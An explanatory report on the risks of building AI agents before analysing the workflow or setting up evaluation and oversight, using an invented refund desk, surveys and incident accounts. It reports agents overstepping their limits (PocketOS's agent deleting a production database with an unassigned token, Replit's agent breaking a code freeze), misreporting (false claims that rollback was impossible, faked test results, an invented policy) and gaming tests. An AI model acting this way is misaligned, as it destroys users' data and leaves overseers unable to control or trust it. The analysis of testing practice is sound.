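# AI agents built without evaluation or oversight: the risks, and the workflow analysis to do first

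## What an AI agent is, and what has to be known before building one

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over several steps by calling tools and reacting to what they return. A language model on its own, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT, takes in text and produces text. An agent can also use tools to search a database, edit a file or pay out money. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) surveyed people who had built 86 agents in production or pilot use. The agents worked in 26 fields, most often technology, finance and corporate services. In the paper's case studies, one agent prepares insurance approvals for clinicians and another helps software engineers sort incidents.

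Organisations often hand work to an AI agent before anyone has established how staff do it now, what counts as doing it well, or who will check the result. Some builders defend this order, and their reasons have some merit.

An imaginary online shop has a refund desk that receives 1,000 requests a week. Each request takes a staff member six minutes, so the desk uses 100 hours of staff time a week. The staff member reads the request, finds the order, verifies the customer, checks that the order is eligible, sets the amount, pays it and notifies the customer. The shop's manager knows only these seven steps so far, and they look easy to automate.

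### Tools, harnesses and workflows

A tool is a function that other software runs at the model's request. At the invented desk, one tool takes an order number and returns the order. The model writes a request to use a tool, and the harness, the software around the model that gives it instructions and tools, carries out the request, so the model never touches the shop's systems directly. To pay a customer, for example, the model writes a payment request, the harness passes it to the payment system and returns the reply, and the model then selects its next step. This loop repeats until the model or the harness ends it. A test of an agent therefore measures the model and the harness together, as Anthropic's guide for builders, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, points out. The same model may do better or worse in a different harness.

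A workflow is the ordered steps, decisions and handoffs by which people or machines get a piece of work done. The desk's workflow includes the seven steps and the handoff to a colleague when a clerk cannot find an order. In a fixed workflow, the builders set the sequence in advance. For example, code always finds the order, then calls a model to classify the complaint, then applies the refund rules. An agent with the same job might ask the customer for a photograph first, or go back and search for a second order.

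Many working systems fall between the two. Pan and colleagues found that 68% of the agents in their survey run at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and that teams knowingly give up some capability for control. Their data, collected between April and November 2025, reflect the models of that time.

### Evaluation and oversight

An evaluation tests an AI system by giving it an input and applying a rule to decide whether the system succeeded. The invented desk can illustrate the named parts of an evaluation.

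- A test case is one task with defined inputs and a stated criterion of success: a customer reports a kettle that arrived broken, and the agent should refund the full price, once.
- A trial is one attempt by the agent at one test case, so ten runs of the kettle request make ten trials.
- A grader is whatever decides if a trial succeeded, whether a program, a model or a person: here, a short program that looks for exactly one payment of the right sum.
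- A transcript is the full record of a trial, including tool calls and their results; it would reveal that the agent paid before it verified the customer.
- The outcome is the state of the world after a trial, as distinct from what the agent says it did: the agent may write "your refund is on its way" when no payment exists.

Anthropic's sketch of a test for a refund agent shows how much someone has to decide before a grader can run. The support ticket must end up resolved and the refund processed. The agent must have verified the customer's identity, paid no more than 100, and sent a confirmation, all within ten turns of conversation. A second language model judges whether the agent showed empathy, explained the result clearly and followed the policy it had looked up. The code is short, but the limit of 100 is a business decision. So is the rule that a resolved ticket requires a payment,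 which would be wrong for every customer the shop should refuse.

Oversight is how people limit and watch what an agent does. Permissions set which systems the agent can reach and what it can do there. For example, the desk's agent might be able to read any order but refund only the one in the request. An approval point is a step where the agent must stop until a person agrees, such as before an unusually large refund. Monitoring means tracking the agent's actions and their results on live work, so that a supervisor gets an alert if, for example, refunds suddenly double.

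### What is different for a tester

Most ordinary software does the same thing each time it gets the same input and data, but an agent may not. Anthropic notes that an agent might succeed in 90% of trials at one task and 50% at another, and that it may fail a task it passed in the previous run. A single successful demonstration is therefore weak evidence that an agent is reliable. An agent that handles 90% of refund requests correctly would pass a single demonstration nine times out of ten, but it would still get 100 requests wrong every week at the hypothetical refund desk.

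The path can also vary in ways the tester did not foresee. Anthropic describes a test in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 had to handle a flight booking. The model found a loophole in the airline's policy and so failed the test as written, although in Anthropic's view it had found a better solution for the customer. An airline might well disagree. Before a test program can grade that trial, people have to decide whose interest the agent serves when the customer's and the company's conflict.

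Agents also change the systems they work in. Ordinary software does this too, but its programmers can read the code and list in advance what it might alter. An agent might alter anything its permissions allow, as the software company PocketOS found when an agent deleted its database. Testers therefore need a copy of the real systems in which payments move no money, and they need to reset it before every trial. Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage on some internal tests by examining the history of changes left by earlier trials.

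Early mistakes also carry forward. Suppose that each of the seven steps at the invented desk goes right 99% of the time, that errors at different steps are independent, and that no later step catches an earlier mistake. All seven steps go right in 0.99^7 of cases, or about 93%, so about 68 of the week's 1,000 requests contain a mistake. At 95% per step, only about 70% of requests are free of mistakes. Real errors are rarely independent. An agent that finds the wrong order can still check that order's eligibility correctly, calculate the correct amount for it, and send a polite message about it. A grader that looked at any one of those later steps alone would pass it.

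### What agents can do now

Agents are nevertheless increasingly capable. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's report of November 20, updated these measurements and added much longer tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the update, recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. It is doubling about every 3.6 months, which would multiply it by ten in a year.

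The time horizon measures task length by how long a person would take, not by how long an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR's standard method is to time human experts on each task, run the agent on the same tasks, and fit a curve to the results. If h is the horizon, the curve gives the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t as 1/(1 + (t/h)^b), where b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is one half. For the new tasks, most of the human times are estimates, as Faisal notes.

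An agent that succeeds half the time on tasks of a given length may succeed consistently on some of them and fail consistently on others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an older model with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. Someone choosing work for an agent cannot use the horizon to determine which group a given task belongs to.

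A shop would also not accept a refund agent that was right only half the time. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, but not a 99% horizon, because that would require many more tasks, all of them very short. A six-minute job may not be trivial even for a model that can manage week-long ones. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for an AI hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. A refund request falls within that range, where the time a task takes a person is a poor guide to whether it will be hard for an AI.

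METR's tasks are also less messy than most jobs. They come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, define success clearly, and need little background, so METR compares them to what a new hire or a freelancer could do. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks. There is less evidence about work that needs judgment. Faisal reports that METR asked models to design evaluations for its own research and found none good enough to use, though Claude Opus 5.5 was borderline and every model a year earlier had fallen clearly short.

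In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their own companies to calculate that extrapolations from METR's chart overstate the 80% horizon on real tasks by a factor of 33 at OpenAI and 41 at Google. These ratios are rough because they compare projected benchmark scores with whatever tasks employees chose to hand over, but their direction is consistent with METR's own warnings. If some of a shop's refund rules are unwritten and known only to its staff, handling refunds is a messy task, even if it is short.

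### Build first, or analyse first

If the manager of the invented desk spent a month studying refunds, staff would put in about 400 more hours on work that an agent might have done. The manager could instead build a prototype now, using a model, some instructions and a connection to the order and payment systems. Anthropic urges teams to write tests early but concedes that they can get surprisingly far at first on manual checks and intuition. It initially developed its own coding agent, Claude Code, through quick changes based on feedback from employees and users, and added formal evaluations later. The makers of Bolt, an app-building agent, began writing evaluations when the product was already widely used. Three-quarters of the teams that Pan and colleagues studied use no formal benchmarks.

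The speed of progress strengthens the case, because a careful study of which steps a model can handle may be out of date before the shop has acted on it. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisits a forecast made in January. The longest horizon METR had measured by then was about five hours, and Cotra expected about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March a new model had been measured at roughly 12 hours, with a very wide margin of error (5.3 to 66 hours), and Cotra, who now works at METR, judged the forecast much too conservative.

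Observing real use also reveals cases that documents leave out. The shop's written procedure probably does not cover a customer who wants to return half of a gift set, but a week of real requests would turn up that case. Anthropic similarly warns that tests can create false confidence if they do not match how people actually use the agent, and says that live monitoring catches problems that artificial cases miss.

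People who favour analysing the workflow first reply that even if a prototype costs little, its mistakes may be expensive. A refund sent to the wrong person, for example, is hard to recover. They also doubt that teams learn as much from use as they seem to, because somebody has to recognise a failure before anyone can learn from it. Few users complain, those who do tend to report severe problems, and a customer who receives too much money has little reason to report it. Anthropic observes that two engineers can read the same specification and come away with different ideas of how the agent should handle an unusual case. If nobody resolves the difference beforehand, whatever the agent happens to do becomes the default, and the team later has to work out its success criteria from a live system.

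Rapid progress also supports this side. Pan and colleagues found that a newer model can break an agent that worked with the old one, so some teams keep older models running alongside newer ones. After every upgrade, teams need to check again whether the agent still does its job. Anthropic estimates that a team with tests can do this in days, while a team without them needs weeks. That estimate is based on Anthropic's experience with its own products and its customers', not on a comparison of similar teams that worked in the two orders.

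The two camps are closer than they sound on how much preparation is enough. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple test cases, which is a modest amount of work, but it wants them drawn from real failures, and a team that has built nothing has no agent failures to draw on. The invented desk can use past refunds that staff got wrong, if anyone recorded them. Otherwise the first failures will have to come from the agent, and it matters a good deal whether they affect real customers. Several of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed released their agents to their own employees first, where mistakes did less harm and someone was there to notice them.

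## How agents fail when the work is poorly understood

Suppose the manager of the invented refund desk gave an agent the seven steps and nothing more. The clerks know that one courier often marks lost parcels as delivered, so they believe customers who say nothing came. The written procedure leaves this out, so the agent refuses those customers. Another customer asks for a refund on a kettle and mentions a broken toaster from an older order, but nobody has decided whether the agent may refund both. The agent reads the purchase date 3/4 as 4 March instead of 3 April, so it treats the return as late, and every later step follows correctly from the wrong date. It records "identity verified" without checking who the customer is. It also writes a clear summary of each complaint for the accounts team, but their software accepts only a reason code.

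The desk's agent has now failed in five ways: the written procedure omitted what staff know, nobody had set the limits of the agent's authority, an early error carried into later steps, plausible output hid skipped work, and the next step could not use the result. Real systems have failed in all five ways. In each case the model made a mistake, which got through because an organisation had left something undecided.

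### Nobody has set the limits of the agent's authority

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use to run reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026, the company was using Cursor, a coding agent, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The next day its founder, Jer Crane, published a long account titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

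The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a test copy of the company's systems, when it found that its login details were not the ones the system expected. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a block of storage at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems. It needed an API token, a string of characters that authorises requests to Railway, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to send a single deletion request, which Railway's software carried out without asking for confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds and erased the production database, the live data that PocketOS's customers relied on.

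The backups were stored in the same volume and were lost with it. The newest other copy Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of them, and Crane spent the day helping those companies rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Railway recovered the data, and Crane announced the recovery on Sunday, according to Leib's (2026) ABC News report, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC that the restoration took 30 minutes once he and Crane had made contact. Railway keeps separate disaster backups offsite, but the deletion made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen. Crane's post predates the recovery, so its statement that three months of reservations were gone no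 longer holds.

The two companies agree that the agent found a powerful token on Crane's side and used it, but they disagree about why the token was so powerful. Crane writes that Railway gave no warning that a token made for managing domains could also delete data, and offered no way to limit a token to certain operations. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab replies for Railway that narrower tokens did exist, limited to one workspace or one project, and that this one had access to the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious. Both accounts can be right, since a token limited to one project might still have been able to delete that project's data. Cooper blamed both a "rogue customer AI" with full permissions and an old route into Railway's system that deleted data immediately. Deletions made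 on Railway's website could be undone for 48 hours, and Railway has since added the same delay to the old route.

Crane also blames Cursor, whose documentation describes guardrails that can stop an agent from destroying production systems. ABC asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, but its report includes no reply from either.

The model mistakenly treated the volume as belonging only to staging, used a key that nobody had given it for the task, and took a drastic step that nobody had requested. PocketOS had not established which keys the agent could access or what each could do, and Crane's account mentions no instruction for what the agent should do when its login failed. Railway had left a fast way to delete a volume available alongside a slower one.

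PocketOS could have rehearsed this with little effort. In a disposable copy of the system, a tester would give the agent a wrong credential, leave a working token in a nearby file, and then check whether anything was missing. A single deletion would have been enough of a warning, though one clean run would prove little. Searching the agent's files for stored tokens would have found the working token however the agent behaved, and trying to restore a backup would have revealed the three-month gap.

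Railway did have tests. Cooper first replied to Crane, "That 1000% shouldn't be possible. We have evals for this." Abdelwahab describes continuous testing of Railway's own agent, which must hold any destructive change until a user has reviewed it. PocketOS's agent was a different product and sent its request straight to Railway's API, where no user reviewed it.

Crane stresses that PocketOS was using the best model on sale, so it could not have avoided the accident by choosing a better one. These accidents have continued with later models. In July 2026, an agent running Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one and destroyed it, and backups saved only part of the data, according to the Russian news report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") (Antipov, 2026).

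### An early error carries forward

The deletion at PocketOS resulted from one wrong assumption about where a volume belonged. A longer series of errors occurred in July 2025 at SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses. Its founder, Jason Lemkin, was building an app with the agent from Replit, a company whose platform lets people without programming skills create software by describing it in plain language. SaaStr later published its own account of the errors.

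After nine days of work, Lemkin had declared a freeze, which meant the agent was to change nothing. The agent queried the database and got back empty results. An empty result can mean that the data is missing, but also that the query is wrong or went to the wrong place. The agent did not find out which before it ran destructive commands that wiped live records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. It then falsely told Lemkin that a rollback, a return to an earlier saved state, was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback that covered database changes, as the technology news site The Stack pointed out. Lemkin seems to have believed the agent at first, and SaaStr says the false statement nearly prevented the recovery, which eventually succeeded.

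The first error led to a second, which nearly led a person to make a third. None of the later steps included a fresh check of the facts, though a check at any of them could have stopped the errors from continuing.

The model acted on an unexplained result, broke the freeze, and made up an answer about recovery. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters against making changes. But the freeze existed only as text in a conversation, and Replit's software did not enforce it. SaaStr also admits it had assumed that the preview and live versions of the app used separate databases, when they shared one.

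A person could have tested that assumption in a minute or two by adding a dummy executive in the preview and looking for the name in the live app. They could have tested the freeze just as easily by asking the agent for a harmless change while it was in effect and seeing whether the platform blocked it.

Within 72 hours Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced separate databases for development and live use, a one-click restore, and a mode in which the agent can only plan. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted the planning mode would enforce a freeze. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent reads live data through a read-only copy, so an agent that misinterprets an empty result cannot delete anything there.

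### Plausible output hides skipped work

Even before the deletion, Lemkin had trouble finding out what the agent had done. TechSpot reports that it hid bugs, produced fake data and misreported the results of unit tests, which are small programs that check whether one piece of code works. Someone who cannot read code must rely mostly on the agent's report, and cannot tell from that report whether the tests actually passed.

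The model produced false reports, and SaaStr had no independent way to check them because the agent that wrote the code was also Lemkin's source for how well it worked. Unit test results are simple to verify, because a team can rerun the tests outside the agent and read the results from the test program. It is harder to verify work that requires judgment, such as reading a customer's complaint before refusing it, because the refusal may look the same whether or not the agent read the complaint.

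An agent's explanation of its own failure needs the same caution. Crane asked the PocketOS agent why it had deleted the volume, and the agent replied that it had guessed instead of verifying and had broken every principle it was given. Newspapers and websites widely reported this as a confession. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* notes that a model generates such text from patterns in its training data and from the current conversation, and that agents may write what seems likely to please the user. An agent will therefore probably apologize to an angry founder who demands an explanation, whatever caused the failure.

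In part of its confession, the agent cited a rule that, read literally, did not cover the deletion. As the agent quoted it, the rule forbids destructive "git commands" unless the user asks for them. Git tracks versions of code, and deleting a storage volume is not a git command. The agent treated the deletion as an even worse breach of the rule, and most people would agree with the spirit of that. Someone investigating such a failure learns more from the transcript and the state of the database afterwards than from the agent's confession.

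### The written procedure omits what staff know

Cursor, the company whose agent PocketOS used, had an earlier failure in its own customer support. Some users were being logged out whenever they switched devices, and they wrote to ask why. According to Fortune, an AI-powered bot signing as "Sam" replied that this was expected under a new login policy, but no such policy existed. Some users were reportedly cancelling their subscriptions by the time a co-founder, Michael Truell, publicly acknowledged the mistake.

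A company's help pages describe how its product is supposed to work, but they rarely cover a fault that appeared this week. Experienced support staff fill the gap with unwritten knowledge. For example, they haven't heard of a policy change, they know several people have complained about the same thing since Monday, and they know which engineer could explain it. The bot seems to have had no documented answer to the question and to have made one up that sounded like documentation. This is an inference, because Fortune does not describe what information the bot had, but it fits what happened.

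The model wrongly made up a policy when it could have replied that it had no answer. The company apparently had no way to pass questions the model couldn't answer to a person, and no one vouched for the reply.

To catch this failure, a team should include test questions that the documents don't answer, and the agent should pass only if it says it can't find an answer or hands the question to a colleague. If all the questions come from the help pages, a bot that invents policies only when those pages have no answer will pass every test. A clerk at the hypothetical desk could supply several suitable cases from memory in an afternoon, starting with the courier that marks lost parcels as delivered.

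### The next step cannot use the result

An agent can also complete its own step correctly without advancing the work, because whoever does the next step needs something else. New York City's chatbot for businesses is a close example, although it often got its own step wrong too. It was simpler than an agent because it only answered questions.

New York Mayor Eric Adams announced the chatbot, which ran on Microsoft's AI service, in October 2023. The city promised business owners "trusted information" from more than 2,000 of its web pages, according to THE CITY (2024), a local news organisation. Reporters from THE CITY and The Markup, an investigative newsroom, tested the chatbot and found that it encouraged businesses to break the law. According to TechRadar, it suggested that landlords could turn away tenants with Section 8 vouchers, a federal rent subsidy, and that shops could refuse cash.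 City law requires shops to accept cash. The chatbot also got the minimum wage wrong.

The city left the chatbot online. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) reports that Adams argued it needed real-world experience to improve. The city added a notice telling visitors to double-check every answer against the links provided and not to use the answers as legal or professional advice.

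That notice made even the correct answers hard to use. If a shop owner asks whether the shop must accept cash and the chatbot correctly answers yes, the owner still has to open the links and read the rule. The chatbot was supposed to spare the owner that work, but the links may well have been the most useful part of its reply.

The chatbot misstated the law, but the city had also not settled what a business owner could safely do with an answer. Its press release and its notice gave incompatible accounts. Before the launch, officials could have collected a few dozen common questions, asked a city lawyer to check the chatbot's replies, and asked some shop owners what they would do after reading them. The lawyer would have caught the false statements, and the owners' responses would have shown whether even correct replies were useful to them. The reporters did something like the lawyer's check,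 but only after the public had started using the chatbot.

Adams's defence resembles the case for building first and has the same weakness. An owner who wrongly refuses cash on the chatbot's advice may never learn that the advice was wrong, let alone report it.

In January 2026 Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "unusable" and said that ending it would help close a budget gap, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). He put its cost at around half a million dollars. In August a state audit found that the city had still only partly carried out recommendations from 2023 on how government should use AI (McDonough, 2026, *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance*).

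### Ordinary access failures

A sceptic could say that the two deletions have little to do with AI. A powerful access token was stored in an ordinary file, and test work shared a database with live customers. An employee could have done the same damage by mistake, and companies have known for decades how to prevent it. The Freedom of the Press Foundation, a nonprofit that supports journalists, attributes the PocketOS loss partly to a decision to give an agent access to production. In Crane's account, nobody made that decision, because the agent was working in staging and found the token itself. Either way, a company that leaves such a token where an agent can find it has a problem with access.

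This objection mostly holds for the deletions. A narrower token might have stopped the agent at PocketOS, and separate databases would have protected SaaStr's live records, whether a person or an agent issued the commands. The proposed and adopted remedies also support the objection. Crane, one of the victims, asks for limited tokens, backups stored away from the original data, and confirmations that an agent cannot complete by itself. Replit's main remedy was to separate the databases.

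Companies control their staff largely through instructions, which staff mostly follow because they remember them and expect consequences. An employee who broke a freeze after eleven written warnings would be unusual, so the comparison between an agent and a careless employee is weaker than it looks. Crane concludes that instructions to a model are "advisory, not enforcing". A company that replaces a clerk with an agent and keeps the same written rules therefore loses some control, even if the agent has the same permissions.

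Abdelwahab adds that an agent works from an interpretation of its task, which can drift. A person who types a deletion command usually knows why. Abdelwahab also claims that people who notice a mistake stop and ask for help, while agents tend to carry on and sometimes make it worse. This overstates how reliably people stop, and Railway had an interest in stressing what was unusual about its customer's agent. But both deletions fit the description, since neither agent stopped to ask when something unexpected happened.

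Speed is a less convincing difference between agents and people. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds, but a person can also wipe a disk with one short command.

The objection fails altogether for the support bot and the city's chatbot, which did their damage by answering questions. Access controls alone can't make the invented refund desk safe either, because its agent must be able to pay refunds to do its job. A limit on the amount would stop a payment of 5,000 for a kettle, but not a refund of the correct price to a customer who should have been refused. A clerk who misunderstands the rule for late returns handles about 400 of the week's 1,000 requests, while colleagues deal with the rest in their own way. If one agent handled all 1,000 with the same misunderstanding, it could mishandle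 every late return that week, even with every permission set correctly.

Setting an agent's permissions well also requires understanding the work, because someone has to know which systems a task needs before blocking access to the rest. At PocketOS, nobody had realised what the domain token could do.

### Why incident reports give no failure rate

These cases show that the five failures can happen and roughly how, but not how often. A failure becomes public only if someone notices it, is willing to describe it, and finds an audience. Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views, and the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, lists articles from several outlets about that one deletion. Counting articles would count the same event several times, while an agent that overpaid customers for a month without anyone noticing might not appear at all.

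Public reports of failures don't show how often agents fail unless we also know how many tasks they attempted and what share of failures became public. If agents attempt n tasks, fail at a share f of them, and a share r of those failures become public, the number of public reports is R = n × f × r, so the failure rate is f = R/(n × r). With ten reports from a hypothetical million tasks, the failure rate is 0.002% if half of all failures become public, but 1%, or 500 times higher, if one in a thousand does. For real agents, nobody knows r, and outsiders rarely know n.

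Some kinds of failure are also more likely to become public than others. PocketOS knew within minutes that its database was gone, whereas it took reporters to find out that New York's chatbot was misstating the law. Deletions by coding agents are therefore probably overrepresented in the public record, and report counts are a poor guide to which kind of failure is most common.

Early reports also remain in circulation after they have been corrected. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), records "significant data loss", although Railway restored the database within days. Anyone who used such entries to estimate the damage from these accidents would count that database as lost.

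## How organisations test their agents today, and how often they fail anyway

Surveys avoid part of the problem with incident reports, because researchers can ask organisations about failures that never became public. But surveys have their own weakness, because recipients choose whether to answer.

Several of the figures above come from a study by Pan and colleagues, who interviewed 20 teams for 30 to 90 minutes each, starting with their own contacts at large technology companies and then searching more widely. Fourteen of these teams had an agent in full production and six were running pilots. The researchers also shared a 47-question survey through a conference, a meetup, an online course and social media. Of the 306 valid responses, 86 concerned agents in production or pilot use.

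All of these agents had therefore reached real users, so a team that tested an agent, found it unreliable and dropped it would not appear among the 86. Pan and colleagues present their percentages as evidence of how practitioners work, not as fixed estimates for the whole industry. They did not measure how often the agents fail.

### People do most of the checking

Of the 31 builders who reported how they evaluate their agents, 74% (about 23) have people check the output, 52% (about 16) have a language model grade the agent's work, and 42% (about 13) use rules, such as a program that verifies a total. The other 55 builders either skipped the question, which was optional, or never saw it because the survey branched. The share of all 86 who have people check the output could therefore be anywhere from 27% to 91%.

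The paper's abstract describes the 74% as depending "primarily" on human evaluation. But respondents could choose several methods, so 74% is the share who use human evaluation at all, whether or not they rely on it most.

The interviews give more detail about the checking. During development, experts help write test cases and judge the agent's answers. Once the agent is live, people approve what it proposes. In one case, an agent recommends a response to a fault in a company's systems and an engineer decides whether to carry it out. This approval catches individual mistakes, but the team learns the agent's error rate only if someone records the rejections. One team used no automated methods and adjusted its agent by hand for each client in response to feedback.

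Checking every output also takes a lot of time. If a clerk at the invented refund desk spent two minutes reviewing each of the week's 1,000 refunds, the reviews would take about 33 hours, a third of the 100 hours that staff now spend on the whole job. Faster reviews would probably miss more errors.

Teams can reduce the amount of human review by having a model judge decide which outputs people see. All the interviewed teams that used model judges combined them with human review. The judge scores its confidence in each response, and experts review the low-scoring responses and a random sample of the high-scoring ones. The sample can help experts find cases where the judge was confident but wrong, though the method still depends on how closely the judge's scores match the experts' own.

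Only 39% of respondents had compared their agent with a baseline, such as existing software or staff doing the same work, and 26% thought no meaningful baseline existed. Some comparisons are difficult. For example, one human resources agent replaced a mixture of staff procedures and older software, so there was no single system to compare it with.

The interviewed teams that did compare usually compared time. Some told Pan and colleagues that an agent taking five minutes is still more than ten times faster than handing the task to an employee with other work to do. But comparing times doesn't show whether the agent makes more mistakes. The manager of the invented desk knows that a refund takes a clerk six minutes, but has no record of how many refunds the clerks get wrong. If an agent got 95% of them right, the manager could not tell whether it was more accurate than the clerks.

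Of the respondents who had evaluated alternatives, 83% preferred their agent to other software or to people doing the work. This is weaker support for agents than it seems, because teams that preferred an alternative would have had little reason to put an agent into production.

### Why most teams have no benchmark

Pan and colleagues define a benchmark as a curated set of tasks with expected outputs. The 15 interviewed teams without a benchmark relied on user feedback, monitoring of live work, and A/B tests, in which different users get different versions of an agent and the team compares the results.

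The teams gave several reasons. Regulated fields have little public data for building benchmarks. The team whose agent prepares insurance approvals and the one whose agent diagnoses faults in online services each needed months to collect examples and have experts label them. Other companies adapt their agent to each client. One firm that automates communications gives its agent different private tools and local dialogue in each deployment, so test cases written for one client may be useless for the next.

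Feedback can also arrive too late to guide development. If the insurance agent prepares a request badly, the team may find out only when someone loses money or a patient's approval is delayed. Coding agents are an exception, because a program can compile and test their code within minutes. This fast feedback may be one reason coding agents have advanced quickly, and it makes them a poor guide to how easily a team can test an agent that handles complaints.

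These reasons explain why companies cannot use a ready-made benchmark, but they are less convincing as reasons for having no private test set. Five of the 20 teams had built one. One started from scratch with answers labelled by experts, and the other four reworked existing material, including logs, support tickets and older test cases. Pan and colleagues saw teams in quite different fields begin with a small set of questions and trusted answers, collect real interactions, and ask experts to review additions. The refund desk also has old tickets, although they record what the clerks decided and not whether the decision was right.

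Seven of the interviewed teams relied on expert review because their tests did not yet cover enough of the work. This can be sensible as a temporary measure, but it becomes risky if the organisation removes the experts before the tests are good enough to replace them.

### Agents that pass their tests and then fail

Agents can pass an organisation's tests before release and still fail in use. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports the August 2026 results of a regular survey of businesses by VentureBeat, a technology news site, to which 140 people responded. Among those whose organisations test before release, 61% said that in the previous 12 months at least one agent or other feature built on a language model had passed internal tests and then failed in front of customers.

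The 61% is the share of organisations that saw a failure, not the share of tested agents that failed, and an organisation that releases more agents has more chances to see one fail. If each release that passes its tests has the same chance p of a customer-facing failure, independently of the others, an organisation with n releases has a chance of 1 − (1 − p)^n of seeing at least one. That chance is 61% for one release if p is 61%, for 20 releases if p is about 4.6%, and for 100 releases if p is about 0.9%. The survey results do not include the number of releases, so they are not enough to calculate p.

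Earlier rounds produced somewhat lower figures. VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) put the share at 50% of 157 organisations, half of which had seen it happen more than once. Renascence's *85% of companies burned by an AI mistake are racing to cut* reports 49% of 108 for July. The rise to 61% in August may reflect a change in who was counted rather than worse agents. The earlier percentages appear to cover all respondents, while August's covers only those that test before release. If four-fifths of July's respondents tested before release, 49% of all respondents would equal 61% of those that tested.

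The August survey also found that organisations were more cautious about letting agents act alone. Among those that deploy autonomous agents, 42% expected to keep requiring human approval for changes to live systems for the foreseeable future, up from 20% in July. Another 32% already approved some low-risk changes on automated test results alone, and 24% were working towards that.

Plumb considers whether a different mix of respondents caused the change. In August, 53% of respondents had the final say on buying AI products, compared with 44% in July. But within that group, the share that allowed unreviewed changes or was building towards them also fell, from 88% to 61%. Plumb concludes that the shift is meaningful, but notes that the July and August respondents were separate, self-selected samples of VentureBeat's readers and panel members.

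Between July and August, the share of respondents using OpenAI's own evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59%. Companies seldom adopt testing tools that quickly, so the August respondents probably differed from July's in more than purchasing authority. That difference could also explain some of the new caution. The increase from 20% to 42% is statistically significant, but a significance test only accounts for chance variation in random samples, and these respondents were not randomly selected. A month earlier, Renascence had described companies with failed agents as moving faster to remove human oversight.

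In the round of 157 organisations, about 78 reported an agent or feature that passed its tests and then failed a customer. Although the sample was self-selected, it shows that the problem is not confined to a few careless firms. The limitation respondents named most often, at 29%, was that their tests matched real-world outcomes poorly, which may help explain these failures. Only 5% fully trusted automated evaluation.

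The survey cannot show how common the problem is among businesses in general. People who have had a bad experience may be keener to answer a survey about reliability, which would make failures look more common than they are. But only about a quarter of the organisations in that round ran real-time quality checks on live traffic, so the rest could easily have missed failures that customers did not report.

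### What published evaluations measure

Researchers' tests may share the weakness that VentureBeat's respondents complained about. For *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims*, Jafari Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues (2025) screened 138 papers from January 2023 to April 2025 and kept 84 that evaluated agents or related systems. They recorded which kinds of quality each paper measured.

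| Quality measured | Examples | Share of the 84 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | task success, accuracy, speed | 83% |
| Safety and governance | robustness, compliance, explainability | 53% |
| Human-centred | trust, ease of use, fit with the workflow | 30% |
| Economic | cost savings, return on investment | 30% |

Only 15% of the papers measured both technical and human-centred qualities. About four (5%) followed a system over time, so most would have missed an agent that gradually got worse as its users or data changed.

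The reviewers counted a paper in a category if it reported at least one relevant measurement, and a paper could count as human-centred even if it used a language model to imitate a user's opinion. The share that asked real people is therefore probably below 30%. But the count also treats every paper alike, even though a paper about a new planning algorithm can't reasonably be expected to report a return on investment. The reviewers acknowledge that companies keep many of their evaluations private, so their sample may not represent industry practice.

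In the published work, 72% of technical measurements referred to a formal benchmark. Most of the companies Pan and colleagues interviewed had no benchmark but plenty of contact with users, which suggests that they face a different problem. A company that copied the researchers' methods would gain repeatable tests, but it would still need to find out whether its staff can use what the agent produces.

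Jafari Meimandi and colleagues go further and argue that the imbalance leads to failed deployments. Their cases include a McDonald's drive-through system that added 260 Chicken McNuggets to an order and the New York City chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice. These two support a different conclusion, because better technical tests, with realistic orders and questions, would probably have caught both faults without a survey of users' trust.

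Their proposed remedy is a single score for real-world effectiveness:

U = w_T T + w_H H + w_R R + w_C C

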